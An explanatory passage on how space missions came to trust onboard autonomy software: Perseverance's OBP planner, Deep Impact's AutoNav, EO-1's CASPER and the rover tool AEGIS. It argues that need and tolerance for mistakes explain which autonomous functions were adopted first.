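Scientists were promised that OBP would have limited autonomy and that they would still decide what each activity did and when it was allowed to happen. The team used OBP for sampling about a week after regular use began, although some colleagues had said sampling was too complex and risky for it ever to handle.

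Fixed sequences remain available for safe mode and software updates, and Waldram reports that the team also used them when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. Keeping both methods for everyday work would have required extra training and more complicated tools, and created more chances for mistakes. The team therefore made sure before release that OBP could handle every ordinary kind of sol.

Fixed sequences are also becoming less useful as a fallback. Hazelrig and colleagues say some current plans would exceed the rover's power limits under any other method, and its nuclear power source weakens every year. The team could still return to fixed sequences, but it would have to give up some of the work that OBP makes possible.

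### Need, evidence or habit

Missions trusted autonomous navigation so early most likely because they needed it. Nobody on Earth can steer a spacecraft through the last minutes before a comet flyby or a landing. Optical AutoNav failed at the asteroid Braille in 1999, yet NASA used its tracker again at comet Borrelly and let AutoNav steer Deep Impact's impactor. If NASA had relied only on evidence that the software worked, the failure at Braille would probably have delayed its use more.

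EO-1 had about eight radio contacts a day and had worked for years without an onboard planner, so need does not explain why it was given one. Its managers could accept the risk because the satellite had met its original goals and most mistakes would lose only images. The same reasoning helps explain why JPL approved AEGIS for the older rovers but not CASPER. A poor choice of rock by AEGIS wastes a measurement, while a poor schedule from CASPER can affect everything the rover does that day.

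Evidence had more influence on how much each system's authority grew after its first use. EO-1's operators shortened their waiting time after a year of good results, and Perseverance's team relaxed OBP's restrictions after months of use. Evidence from one spacecraft had less influence on other missions. CASPER had planned EO-1's observations for 12 years by the time the satellite retired in 2017, but no Mars rover used an onboard scheduler until 2023.

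Habit probably explains part of that gap, along with slow computers and the two-year pause in OBP's development. Habit does less to explain which functions came first, because engineers accepted unfamiliar software quickly when they needed it or could tolerate its mistakes. On most missions, they didn't need onboard repair based on Livingstone's diagnoses and couldn't tolerate its mistakes.
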